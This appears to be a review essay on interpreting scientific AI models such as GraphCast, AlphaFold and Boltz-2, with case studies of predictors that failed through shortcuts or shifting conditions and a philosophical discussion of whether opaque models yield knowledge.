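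With the limit of 32, the autoencoder reconstructs the lists best when each feature captures something that recurs often in GraphCast's numbers. If there were no limit, it could reconstruct them in countless ways, few of them meaningful. The autoencoder gets no labels, so researchers work out what a feature represents afterwards by mapping where and when it is active. The method assumes that the network stores information as sums of patterns, and it always loses some of that information. MacMillan and Ouellette found that the reconstruction got worse as they allowed fewer active features.

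### Features for cyclones and sea ice

To find out whether any feature tracked cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette used maps of cyclones from 2019 to 2021 that people had labelled by hand. They scored each feature with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the points flagged by a feature that really are in a cyclone, with recall (R), the share of the cyclone points that it flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

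If cyclones cover 100 points and a feature flags 50 points, 36 of them correctly, its precision is 72%, its recall is 36% and its F1 is 0.48. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. Simple accuracy would be useless because points outside cyclones outnumber points inside them by about 10,000 to one, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

The best feature for identifying cyclones had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The feature was active in every major ocean basin that has cyclones, and it followed individual storms, including Typhoon Hagibis. Its score probably understates its performance, because MacMillan and Ouellette counted points only partly inside a storm as having no storm. The neuron is no use for finding cyclones, although it scored higher than the roughly 0.0002 expected from flagging points at random.

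The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. A single neuron scored 0.30, better than the best feature from one of the autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this is because atmospheric rivers are closely related to the amount of water vapour in the air. No feature scored above 0.1 for blocking, in which a weather pattern stalls for days. GraphCast may still represent blocking in a form spread across many features.

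GraphCast's input and output include no sea ice data, yet one feature followed the extent of Arctic ice through the year and another followed Antarctic ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from other data, though they stress that they found only a correlation. The input does include sunlight and air temperature, and a feature for cold polar seas would follow much the same seasonal pattern. A stricter test would use years with unusually little ice for the season.

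Some features would appear in any network that processes weather data, even an untrained one. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore repeated the procedure on a copy of GraphCast with random weights instead of trained ones. Its features also rose and fell daily and yearly, so those rhythms come from the data. But the most active features of the random network mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained network followed the weather more closely. They made this comparison by eye, on the 20 most active features of each network. It is stronger evidence that training produced the cyclone feature, which follows moving storms, than that it produced the sea-ice features, which are seasonal and confined to one region, much like the features of the random network.

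Other features reflected GraphCast's design. Its developers built the mesh by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid into smaller triangles, so the earliest points have more and longer links than the rest. Some features were active on this mesh, often regardless of the weather. Part of GraphCast's calculation therefore has no counterpart in the atmosphere, though MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether this makes the forecasts worse.

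Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, used a simpler method, principal component analysis, which finds the pattern along which a set of numbers varies most. Around the Sahel, the main pattern in a small version of GraphCast followed humidity. It was strong throughout Nigeria on a day in June, but only in the southern half on a day in December. The researchers looked mainly at the last round, just before GraphCast turns its numbers into a forecast that includes humidity, so information about humidity had to be present in some form. They present such patterns only as hypotheses for further work.

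### Strengthening a hurricane from inside

Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) make this point in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* about protein language models, which developers train on amino-acid sequences much as they train chatbots on text. They add that explanations of how such a model reaches its answers cannot be checked against the real process, because nobody has a record of it. Intervening on the model partly avoids this problem, because anyone can see whether the output changes.

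MacMillan and Ouellette intervened on the cyclone feature in a forecast of Hurricane Ida that began on 28 August 2021, as the storm started to intensify rapidly. At each of the forecast's 40 steps, they multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + γ, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5. They left everything else unchanged, including the part of each list that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The higher they set γ, the stronger the storm became. At 0.5 it intensified far beyond what is physically possible. With the other settings it kept roughly to its usual path and weakened over land.

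They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around a hurricane, the pressure should roughly balance the wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv.

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind around the eye, and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At Ida's latitude, with a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the eye, the first term on the right is about 15 times as large as the second. Because the first term contains v squared, a wind 10% stronger needs a pressure slope about 20% steeper. Raising wind and pressure by the same percentage would therefore break the balance. Under moderate changes to the feature, GraphCast's forecasts kept the balance and largely conserved the mass of the air.

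This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the feature, especially as every cyclone that MacMillan and Ouellette tested responded in a similar way. The evidence would be stronger if the same change to an unrelated feature did not affect the storms. The balance of wind and pressure is weaker evidence that the feature itself contains the physics of a hurricane. MacMillan and Ouellette note that the eight rounds of calculation after the one they altered may have corrected an unrealistic change. An account of the mechanism would also have to explain how GraphCast calculates the feature and what the later rounds do with it.

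### Different autoencoders, different features

Which features researchers find depends partly on the autoencoder, even though features look like natural candidates for the parts of a mechanism. For *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same numbers from GraphCast's eighth round, changing only the random starting point. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

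Each autoencoder produced its own set of features. The feature that best matched a cyclone's position had a typical F1 of 0.512 in one set and 0.345 in another. In some sets it scored far higher than the next best feature, and in others the two scored almost the same. In one set, a different feature best matched the storm's pattern of low pressure.

The overall arrangement was more stable across the five sets. Each had several features related to a cyclone's position and several related to its strength, and some of the position features also matched its pressure pattern. Even the best feature detected cyclones only incompletely. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, this feature was weak while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.846 near the storm's peak, and faded before the storm did.

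Liu and colleagues also trained autoencoders on each of the other 15 rounds. In the first seven rounds, the best position feature generally matched a cyclone's current position at least as well as its position six hours later. From the eighth round on, it generally matched the later position better. This would be expected if GraphCast computes a storm's movement gradually. But the study did not change any features, and Liu and colleagues note that a match does not show that GraphCast relies on a feature. They also describe work by Mathai and colleagues, published in October 2026, in which GraphCast features tracked the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persisted through the model's rounds.

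A feature that changes with the autoencoder's random starting point is less clearly a part of GraphCast than a membrane channel is of a nerve cell, since the channel is there whichever microscope a biologist uses. The feature may be one of many ways to divide up the same numbers inside the model.

Researchers are still developing these methods for language models too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and described a new version. Anthropic has also trained its language model, Claude, to translate its own internal activity into text that people can read.

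### Whether AlphaFold learned an energy function

AlphaFold 2's designers gave its main calculation no formula for a protein's energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that it had learned an approximate energy function, which it uses to judge how good any given arrangement of the protein is. In their view, the network uses related sequences to narrow the search through an enormous number of possible arrangements. Coevolution shows roughly which parts of the protein touch, so the network starts close to a low-energy arrangement and only has to search nearby. This would explain why AlphaFold's accuracy drops considerably without related sequences, although a real protein folds without any.

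Roney and Ovchinnikov tested the idea by using AlphaFold to rank candidate structures for a protein by quality. A physicist could do this by calculating each candidate's energy and ranking the lowest first. AlphaFold's estimates of the candidates' accuracy were as good as those from the best methods of the time, so it can be used in place of an energy function, at least for this task.

Ranking is a lenient test, however, because it needs only the right order. How often a protein takes each of its shapes depends on the size of the energy differences:

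p₂/p₁ = exp(−ΔE/kT).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of two states, and ΔE is the difference in their free energy, which also accounts for how many arrangements each state includes. At room temperature, kT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, so a state 1.4 kilocalories per mole higher than another occurs about a tenth as often, and one 2.8 higher occurs about a hundredth as often. A score could rank every state correctly and still give badly wrong estimates of how often each occurs.

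*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold's scores correlated with how strongly proteins bind to another protein, LC8. This is evidence about the size of energy differences as well as their order. The paper concludes that AlphaFold probably learned an energy function, but one that is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near the energy minima. Such a function would be enough to find a protein's final shape, but it would be a poor guide to the intermediate shapes and energy barriers the chain passes through as it folds.

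### The shapes that Boltz-2 rarely produces

Boltz-2 and other co-folding models start from random numbers, so they can give a different structure each time. If Boltz-2 had learned an energy function like nature's, it would produce each shape about as often as the real protein takes it. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, measured how often Boltz-2 produces each shape. Running the model many times and counting would be too slow for rare shapes, since a shape with a probability of 0.0025% turns up about once in 40,000 runs.

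Hasyim instead adapted transition path sampling, which physicists use to study rare events in simulations. As Boltz-2 removes the noise from its starting positions in stages, it also adds a little fresh noise. The method stores the whole series of stages that led to one structure. It then picks a stage, keeps everything before it, and slightly changes the random numbers from there on. Each random number ξ becomes

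ξ′ = ρξ + √(1 − ρ²) z,

where z is a new random number and ρ is between 0 and 1. When ρ is close to 1, the change is small. Boltz-2 then runs the remaining stages again and produces a new structure.

Repeating this would mostly give common shapes, so Hasyim added a penalty V that builds up on shapes the search has already visited. The method accepts a new structure with probability

min(1, exp(V_old − V_new)).

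The search always accepts a structure with a lower penalty than the current one, and about 37% of the time it accepts one whose penalty is higher by 1. When it rejects a structure, it keeps the current one and tries again. Over thousands of rounds, this pushes the search into rare shapes. Because the penalty is known exactly, Hasyim could correct for it and estimate how often Boltz-2 would produce each shape without it.

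For chignolin, a designed protein of ten amino acids, Boltz-2 predicted the right folded shape, but its predictions were unfolded just 0.0025% of the time, compared with about 45% in experiments. By the formula for p₂/p₁, this is an error of roughly 6 kilocalories per mole. Boltz-2 made the same kind of error on EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that helps cells build other proteins. When EF-Tu is bound to the small molecule GDP, its crystal structure is open, but Boltz-2 almost always predicted a closed one. A physics-based energy calculation did not clearly favour either form, so the strong preference for the closed form comes from Boltz-2.

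The best evidence that Boltz-2 had learned some physics came from EF-Tu on its own. Boltz-2 produced a closed form of the protein 99.98% of the time and an open form 0.003% of the time, and the training data contain structures like both. Hasyim also found a half-open form, with a probability of 0.018%, that resembled nothing in the training data. Hasyim then moved the protein in small steps along the path between the closed and open forms, calculating its energy with two force fields, which are models of the forces between atoms. The half-open form was exactly at a low point in the energy with one force field, but the energy kept rising through it with the other. So only one of the two calculations fully supports the new form, and there is no crystal structure to check it against.

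Hasyim also found signs of memorisation. In three complexes of a protein and a small molecule, all newer than the training data, Hasyim measured how closely each predicted position of the molecule resembled positions in that data. For one complex, Boltz-2 gave the correct position 74% of the time, even though that position was unlike any in the training data. For another, every position that Boltz-2 produced was at least 20 ångströms from the correct one and looked much more like the training data than the correct one did. The results for the third complex could not distinguish memorisation from physics, because the correct position resembled the training data.

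Boltz-2 made a more basic chemical error with the antibiotic aurodox. The molecule has 11 atoms whose neighboring atoms could be arranged in either of two mirror-image ways, and real aurodox has only one arrangement at each. At eight of the 11, Boltz-2 predicted the wrong arrangement about half the time. Hasyim did not use Boltz-2's optional correction for such errors.

Hasyim's method measures the combined effect of Boltz-2's calculations on its output. It does not identify which numbers inside the network store the physics and which store memorized structures.

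### Weakening AlphaFold 2

Mehta changed numbers inside AlphaFold 2, in most experiments by reducing those in some of the Evoformer's blocks to about three quarters of their size. The study generated two million structures, but one independent researcher carried it out, and it covered only three proteins.

The best results came from ubiquitin, whose contacts broke in the same order as in experiments. With mild weakening, the parts of ubiquitin that shifted most were also the most flexible in a long physics-based simulation, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. The correlation was still 0.66 to 0.79 after Mehta allowed for how deeply each amino acid is buried in the protein, which by itself predicts much of its flexibility. As with Boltz-2 and chignolin, the pattern was roughly right but the size was wrong, with movements about 18 times smaller than in the simulation.

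KaiB, a protein from the internal clock of some bacteria, switches between two folds, but AlphaFold 2 predicts only one. None of Mehta's 71,775 KaiB structures had the other fold. As the weakening increased, the structures lost their resemblance to both folds at the same time. This agrees with other evidence that AlphaFold lacks the information to find many second folds, though stronger or different changes might still reveal KaiB's.

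AlphaFold 2 comes in five separately trained versions. All five responded to weakening in nearly the same way for ubiquitin, but each produced its own range of structures for alpha-synuclein, a protein involved in Parkinson's disease that has no fixed shape. The average size of the alpha-synuclein structures varied by 14.6% between versions, compared with 2.3% for ubiquitin. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* reports that separate training runs of OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, tended to learn structure in similar stages. Mehta's results suggest that similar training can still lead to different predictions when the data do not determine the answer.

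When Mehta changed the network's trained parameters, the predicted structures changed, so those parameters affect the output. But Mehta weakened so many at once that the experiment cannot show which ones matter for a particular contact. Some effects may also have more to do with how the network is built than with proteins. Weakening the first three blocks destroyed ubiquitin's predicted structure, but weakening the first two or the first four did not, and Mehta has only a tentative explanation. Mehta considers the physical interpretation well supported but not proven, and does not rule out that the network simply fails gradually.

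### From the network to nature

MacMillan and Ouellette hope that studying how GraphCast's features interact will reveal physical processes that meteorologists have missed. So far, researchers have mostly identified features by comparing them with known phenomena, such as cyclones and sea ice. A feature that represented something unknown would be harder to recognise, and researchers would still have to find it in the real atmosphere.

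Mehta and Hasyim's protein studies contain predictions that experiments could test. Mehta predicts that future measurements of alpha-synuclein will fall within the range of sizes on which all five versions of AlphaFold 2 agree. Physics-based simulations already cover that range, so a correct prediction would add little. The half-open form of EF-Tu would be a better test. Single-molecule measurements have already found EF-Tu in many arrangements between closed and open. Boltz-2 predicts a form in which one loop has already refolded while the protein has turned only partway, and experimenters could look for that combination.

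## Accurate predictors that failed, and mechanisms that misled

Learned weather models and AlphaFold have been in wide use for only a few years, so they have had little time to fail. Some older predictors in public health and medicine also had good records but then failed, and researchers have since worked out why. Doctors have also made the opposite mistake of putting too much trust in a plausible mechanism.

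### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past CDC figures and kept the 45 that fit best. Among that many terms, a one-in-a-million coincidence would turn up about 50 times. The engineers had to remove some terms by hand, such as those about high school basketball, which is played in flu season.

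The search terms Google kept still tracked winter as well as flu. Flu Trends missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and Google revised the model. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's.

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the errors than the usual explanation, which was that alarming news stories had led healthy people to search for flu. News stories could hardly account for two years of errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Suppose a model estimates 10 doctor visits for every 1,000 flu searches. If the suggestions lead the same sick people to make 2,000 searches, the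 model will estimate 20 visits. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not confirm this explanation. But searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors.

A simple projection from old CDC figures had an average error about a third smaller than Flu Trends did. Combining the two and correcting for recent errors cut Flu Trends' error by more than half, so the searches did contain useful information. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stressed in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, that such problems are not inherent to big data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

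### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in the United States that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77.

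Another system was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% without it, while 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records correctly gives a patient with asthma a 5% risk. If a hospital sends such patients home because their risk is low, 20% of them die. Tests on more past records would not reveal the danger, because the patients in those records also received intensive care.

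The researchers never used the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem but could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a 2017 talk, adds that the 1990s network had probably also learned that a history of chest pain or heart disease lowers the risk. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable system had no rules about either.

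By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a model that shows each factor's effect as a graph, which doctors can inspect and correct. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the uncorrected version good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer may only need to know how patients fare under the usual care.

If a hospital had acted on the asthma prediction, more patients would have died than the model predicted, and someone might have noticed. In other cases, acting on a prediction makes it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer, then decides to reserve it for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours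 die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it better. The table adds made-up survival rates for two groups of equal size.

| Policy | Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

The new policy harms patients, yet the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more in survival. A calibration check would reveal the change, since the model predicted 50% survival for the second group and only 30% survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will correctly predict 30% and the check will no longer detect the harm. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares such a state to an echo chamber, because data collected after people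 start using the model no longer contradict its predictions.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC for detecting pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

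The network did much worse on each hospital's X-rays separately, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's, so a model could score well on the mixture just by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. Most parts of the image contained some clue to the hospital, including the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right.

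This showed only that a pneumonia network could have recognised the hospital, so the researchers changed the training data to test whether it did. When they selected X-rays so that 5% from both Mount Sinai and the NIH showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they changed the shares to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. But the higher score at the original hospitals is good evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict the disease.

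Testing at another hospital can catch this fault, but it can't catch reliance on a clue that every hospital shares. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that learned to detect the tube could do well at many hospitals and still miss patients who had not yet received one.

Researchers now know to test models at other hospitals, but the models can still do worse there. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* (2023) reports that four standard networks did well on a public dataset from Guangzhou but worse on data from a hospital in Hainan, especially at telling bacterial from viral pneumonia.

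### Which failures could affect weather models and AlphaFold

These cases show three ways a predictor can fail. Conditions can change after training, as they did when Google changed its search engine. People can act on a prediction and change the outcome, as a hospital would by sending asthma patients home. Or the model can rely on a stand-in for the real cause, as a falling barometer is for the changes in the air that bring a storm. A failure can involve more than one of these. For example, asthma was a stand-in for intensive care, but relying on it was dangerous only if someone acted on the prediction.

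Learned weather models could become less accurate because, although the laws of motion stay the same, the climate changes, and so do the programs that supply the starting state. The AIFS's forecasts, for example, got worse when ECMWF improved its analyses, until further training corrected them. Forecasters can notice such a fault within days, but Google Flu Trends shows that noticing is not enough, since its estimates disagreed with the CDC's figures for two years. AlphaFold is less exposed to such changes because, under the same conditions, a given chain of amino acids will fold next year as it does today. Only the questions people use it to answer change, for instance when chemists ask about new kinds of drug.

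Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, but this is mostly a problem for forecasts about people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this distinction to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts differ from forecasts of natural events because people respond to them. An evacuation does not change a hurricane's path, and publishing a protein's predicted shape does not change the protein. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes one exception, which is that climate forecasts can influence policy and therefore the weather of later decades. AlphaFold's predictions could also affect the records used to check it. If crystallographers start from a prediction and their measurements are too weak to correct an error in it, the error could end up in the Protein Data Bank.

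Unlike a forecast of a hurricane's path, a forecast of its death toll can change the outcome, because people may evacuate in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then leads to few cases, and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so no forecast can be right. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. But a good record on ordinary forecasts does not test whether they can predict what would happen under each policy.

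Both kinds of model could rely on a stand-in for a cause. Weather models have less need to, because their input includes the winds, temperatures and pressures that produce tomorrow's weather, although the AIFS had probably learned some errors in the older analyses. AlphaFold 2 uses a stand-in by design, because the related sequences in its input exert no force on the folding chain. This stand-in can fail when someone alters a protein, which may be why co-folding models still placed ATP in binding sites that could no longer hold it.

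### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, usually because the heart's rhythm failed. Some drugs reduced the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would also prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. It included only patients whose extra beats had decreased on one of three drugs, and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

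| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Encainide and flecainide caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they continued with the third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk. Healio's *Clinical Trials* notes that the findings led to advice against using drugs of the same class as these two in patients with coronary artery disease. A fuller analysis in 1991 confirmed the extra deaths but did not show how the drugs had caused them.

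Defenders of mechanistic explanation can rightly reply that the doctors had only part of a mechanism, and that a complete one would have included the drugs' harmful effects. But the doctors could not have known what was missing until they ran the trial. They also made a mistake much like the X-ray network's by treating fewer extra beats as a stand-in for a lower risk of death.

### London's argument and the main reply

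In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medical history to argue that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation. London observed that people expect experts to explain their advice because experts in some fields can. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand, since engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

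Medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more than the tumour, because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though researchers usually have a theory of how each should work. London concluded that careful tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. If an opaque model diagnoses a disease more accurately than one doctors can follow, choosing the second may lead to avoidable deaths. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm evidence that other benefits outweigh the loss of accuracy.

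London argued that hospitals should use accurate models only for the specific tasks on which they have been tested, and only after trials have compared their effects on patients with those of existing care. London thought the pneumonia model was right about the risk to asthma patients under usual care. It would have been a mistake to use it to predict what would happen to them without that care. Being able to see how a model makes its predictions may even encourage this mistake, because people tend to treat the patterns in it as causes.

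Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that more accurate predictions do not necessarily make patients healthier, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with them. Experts often reject a computer's advice, especially when they cannot see the reasons for it. In an invented example, doctors alone are right 75% of the time, and an opaque model is right 90% of the time. If doctors follow the opaque model in a random half of cases, they are right 82.5% of the time. If they instead follow a model whose reasons they can see, which is right 86% of the time, in a random 90% of cases, they are right about 85% of the time, so the less accurate model could help patients more.

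Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that readable models have to be less accurate. The pneumonia data support her view to some extent. Caruana and colleagues' readable model had an AUC of 0.857 on one set of patients, slightly better than the two more complex methods they compared it with. But those data included 46 facts about each patient, such as age and heart rate, whereas a weather map contains millions of numbers.

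The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque models could bring large benefits, and the trials London asked for would show whether doctors ignore a model's advice. The comparison with aspirin and lithium supports London's case only if such trials take place. Trials show what a drug does, but a model's accuracy on past records does not show what will happen when doctors start acting on its predictions.

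## Whether an opaque model can give knowledge or understanding

London asked whether doctors should rely on an accurate model when they cannot follow how it produces its results. Philosophers of science have also asked whether a prediction can count as scientific knowledge when nobody can say what principle lies behind it, and whether scientists can use an opaque model to understand why something happens. The answers to these two questions may differ, since a sailor can know that high water comes at noon without understanding tides.

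### Zakharova's trilemma

Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, starts from the way biologists use AlphaFold's database. Most of them take a predicted structure and work with it, without an experiment to confirm it. In drug discovery, for example, researchers use predicted structures to generate candidate molecules. They later test some of the molecules in a laboratory, but not the structures. Zakharova then sets out three claims that each seem reasonable but cannot all be true:

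- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it and no human has any way of getting at it.

Suppose that AlphaFold's untested predictions are knowledge, and that an untested prediction is knowledge only if it follows from a principle that is itself part of scientific knowledge. Biologists have no general theory of how a sequence determines a protein's shape, so the principle behind AlphaFold's predictions can only be inside AlphaFold, where nobody can read it. Some scientific knowledge would then be strongly opaque.

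The demand for a known principle comes from cases such as Halley's comet. Astronomers know that it will return in 2061 because they can derive the date from a theory. Zakharova argues that a good record is no substitute for such a principle. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets knows the odds, but does not know that the ticket will lose. Doctors know that paracetamol reduces fever, though not exactly how, but they do not know that it will work for a particular patient. Similarly, a biologist can know how often AlphaFold is right without knowing that it is right about a particular protein.

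The lottery comparison fits AlphaFold's predictions for altered proteins better than its predictions for natural ones. A ticket holder has no evidence about their particular ticket, and would expect to lose even with the winning one. AlphaFold's prediction depends on the protein's sequence, and when two natural proteins have different shapes, it usually predicts different shapes for them. But for some altered versions of Gbeta1, it predicted a normal shape that the chain could not have held.

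The lottery argument also applies to weather forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain does not know that it will rain, whether the figure comes from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble or from GenCast. She may know the chance of rain, and good calibration over many forecasts is evidence that she does. The trilemma is less of a puzzle for weather because meteorologists can derive a second forecast from the known laws of atmospheric motion, while biologists cannot do the same for most proteins.

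### Which claim to give up

Zakharova argues that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque, using the philosopher Alexander Bird's theory of scientific knowledge. According to Bird, knowledge can belong to science as a social system without any individual having it in mind. For example, a textbook in a library can contain scientific knowledge even if nobody remembers what is in it. Something counts as known to science if people could state it as a proposition, if procedures such as peer review filter out errors, and if it contributes to further research or decisions.

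AlphaFold's predictions fit this account fairly well. Zakharova also applies it to the hidden principle, which is harder to accept because people can open the textbook but can't read the principle. Zakharova replies that access has mattered only because humans have so far done most of the research, and that the hidden principle already guides research by supplying structures. But a homing pigeon's sense of direction also guided people's decisions for centuries, and nobody counted it as scientific knowledge.

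Zakharova also assumes that AlphaFold contains a general principle of folding, and leaves open whether real proteins follow it. The evidence for such a principle is mixed. AlphaFold can rank candidate structures about as well as an energy function, but it seems to rely partly on memorization when it predicts the structures of proteins that switch folds. McCormick (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Position*. When scientists have many measurements that are only indirect signs of the causes, many incompatible mechanisms can produce almost the same patterns in the data. Accurate prediction is then weak evidence for any one of them.

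A traditional empiricist would instead deny that AlphaFold produces knowledge, and would treat its predictions as hypotheses that become knowledge when an experiment confirms them. Zakharova objects that this distinction makes no practical difference, because biologists use predicted and measured structures in the same way and both can be wrong. But Terwilliger and colleagues found that even the regions AlphaFold predicts with the highest confidence tend to be less accurate than good experimental structures, which gives a chemist fitting a drug into a protein's binding pocket a practical reason to treat the two differently.

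Zakharova also replies to the empiricist that scientists have often treated untested predictions as knowledge. In 1846 astronomers inferred another planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and then found Neptune where they expected it. But similar reasoning about Mercury's orbit later led astronomers to predict a nonexistent planet close to the Sun, so even a prediction from a well-tested theory can need checking.

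The remaining option is to relax the demand for a known principle. An untested prediction could then also count as knowledge if it came from enough data of the right type, through methods that filter out errors. Zakharova objects that this only restates that AlphaFold is reliable and leaves its predictions dependent on a principle that nobody knows. Still, it seems the least problematic way out of the trilemma, because it doesn't require treating a hidden principle as knowledge, and predictions from an oracle about which people know nothing still wouldn't count.

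### Reliable processes and leads to test

The philosophers Durán and Formanek had already defended a similar position, computational reliabilism, in 2018 for computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. They argued that a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is a reliable process for producing true beliefs. People can judge its reliability from outside by verifying that the program calculates correctly, validating its results against measurements, checking that the results are robust, and asking experts whether they make sense.

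Zakharova doubts that computational reliabilism works for AlphaFold, because nobody can validate a structure that nobody has measured, and experts have no theory to judge it by. The first objection is too strong, since it would also rule out relying on tomorrow's IFS forecast, which nobody can check today. Validation always uses other cases, and daily weather forecasts have more similar cases to check against than AlphaFold's predictions for unusual proteins, so computational reliabilism supports the forecasts more.

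GraphCast and AlphaFold are harder to verify than the IFS. A programmer can check whether the IFS solves the equations of motion correctly, but GraphCast and AlphaFold have no such equations to solve. A programmer can check their arithmetic, but not whether it is the right arithmetic for the atmosphere or a protein.

The philosopher Eamon Duede avoids much of this problem by looking at what scientists do with a network's output. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. If scientists treat the output as a lead and then test it, the test justifies their conclusion, even though nobody can follow how the network produced the output. Lupas's team did this when they used AlphaFold's prediction to interpret their X-ray measurements of a membrane protein.

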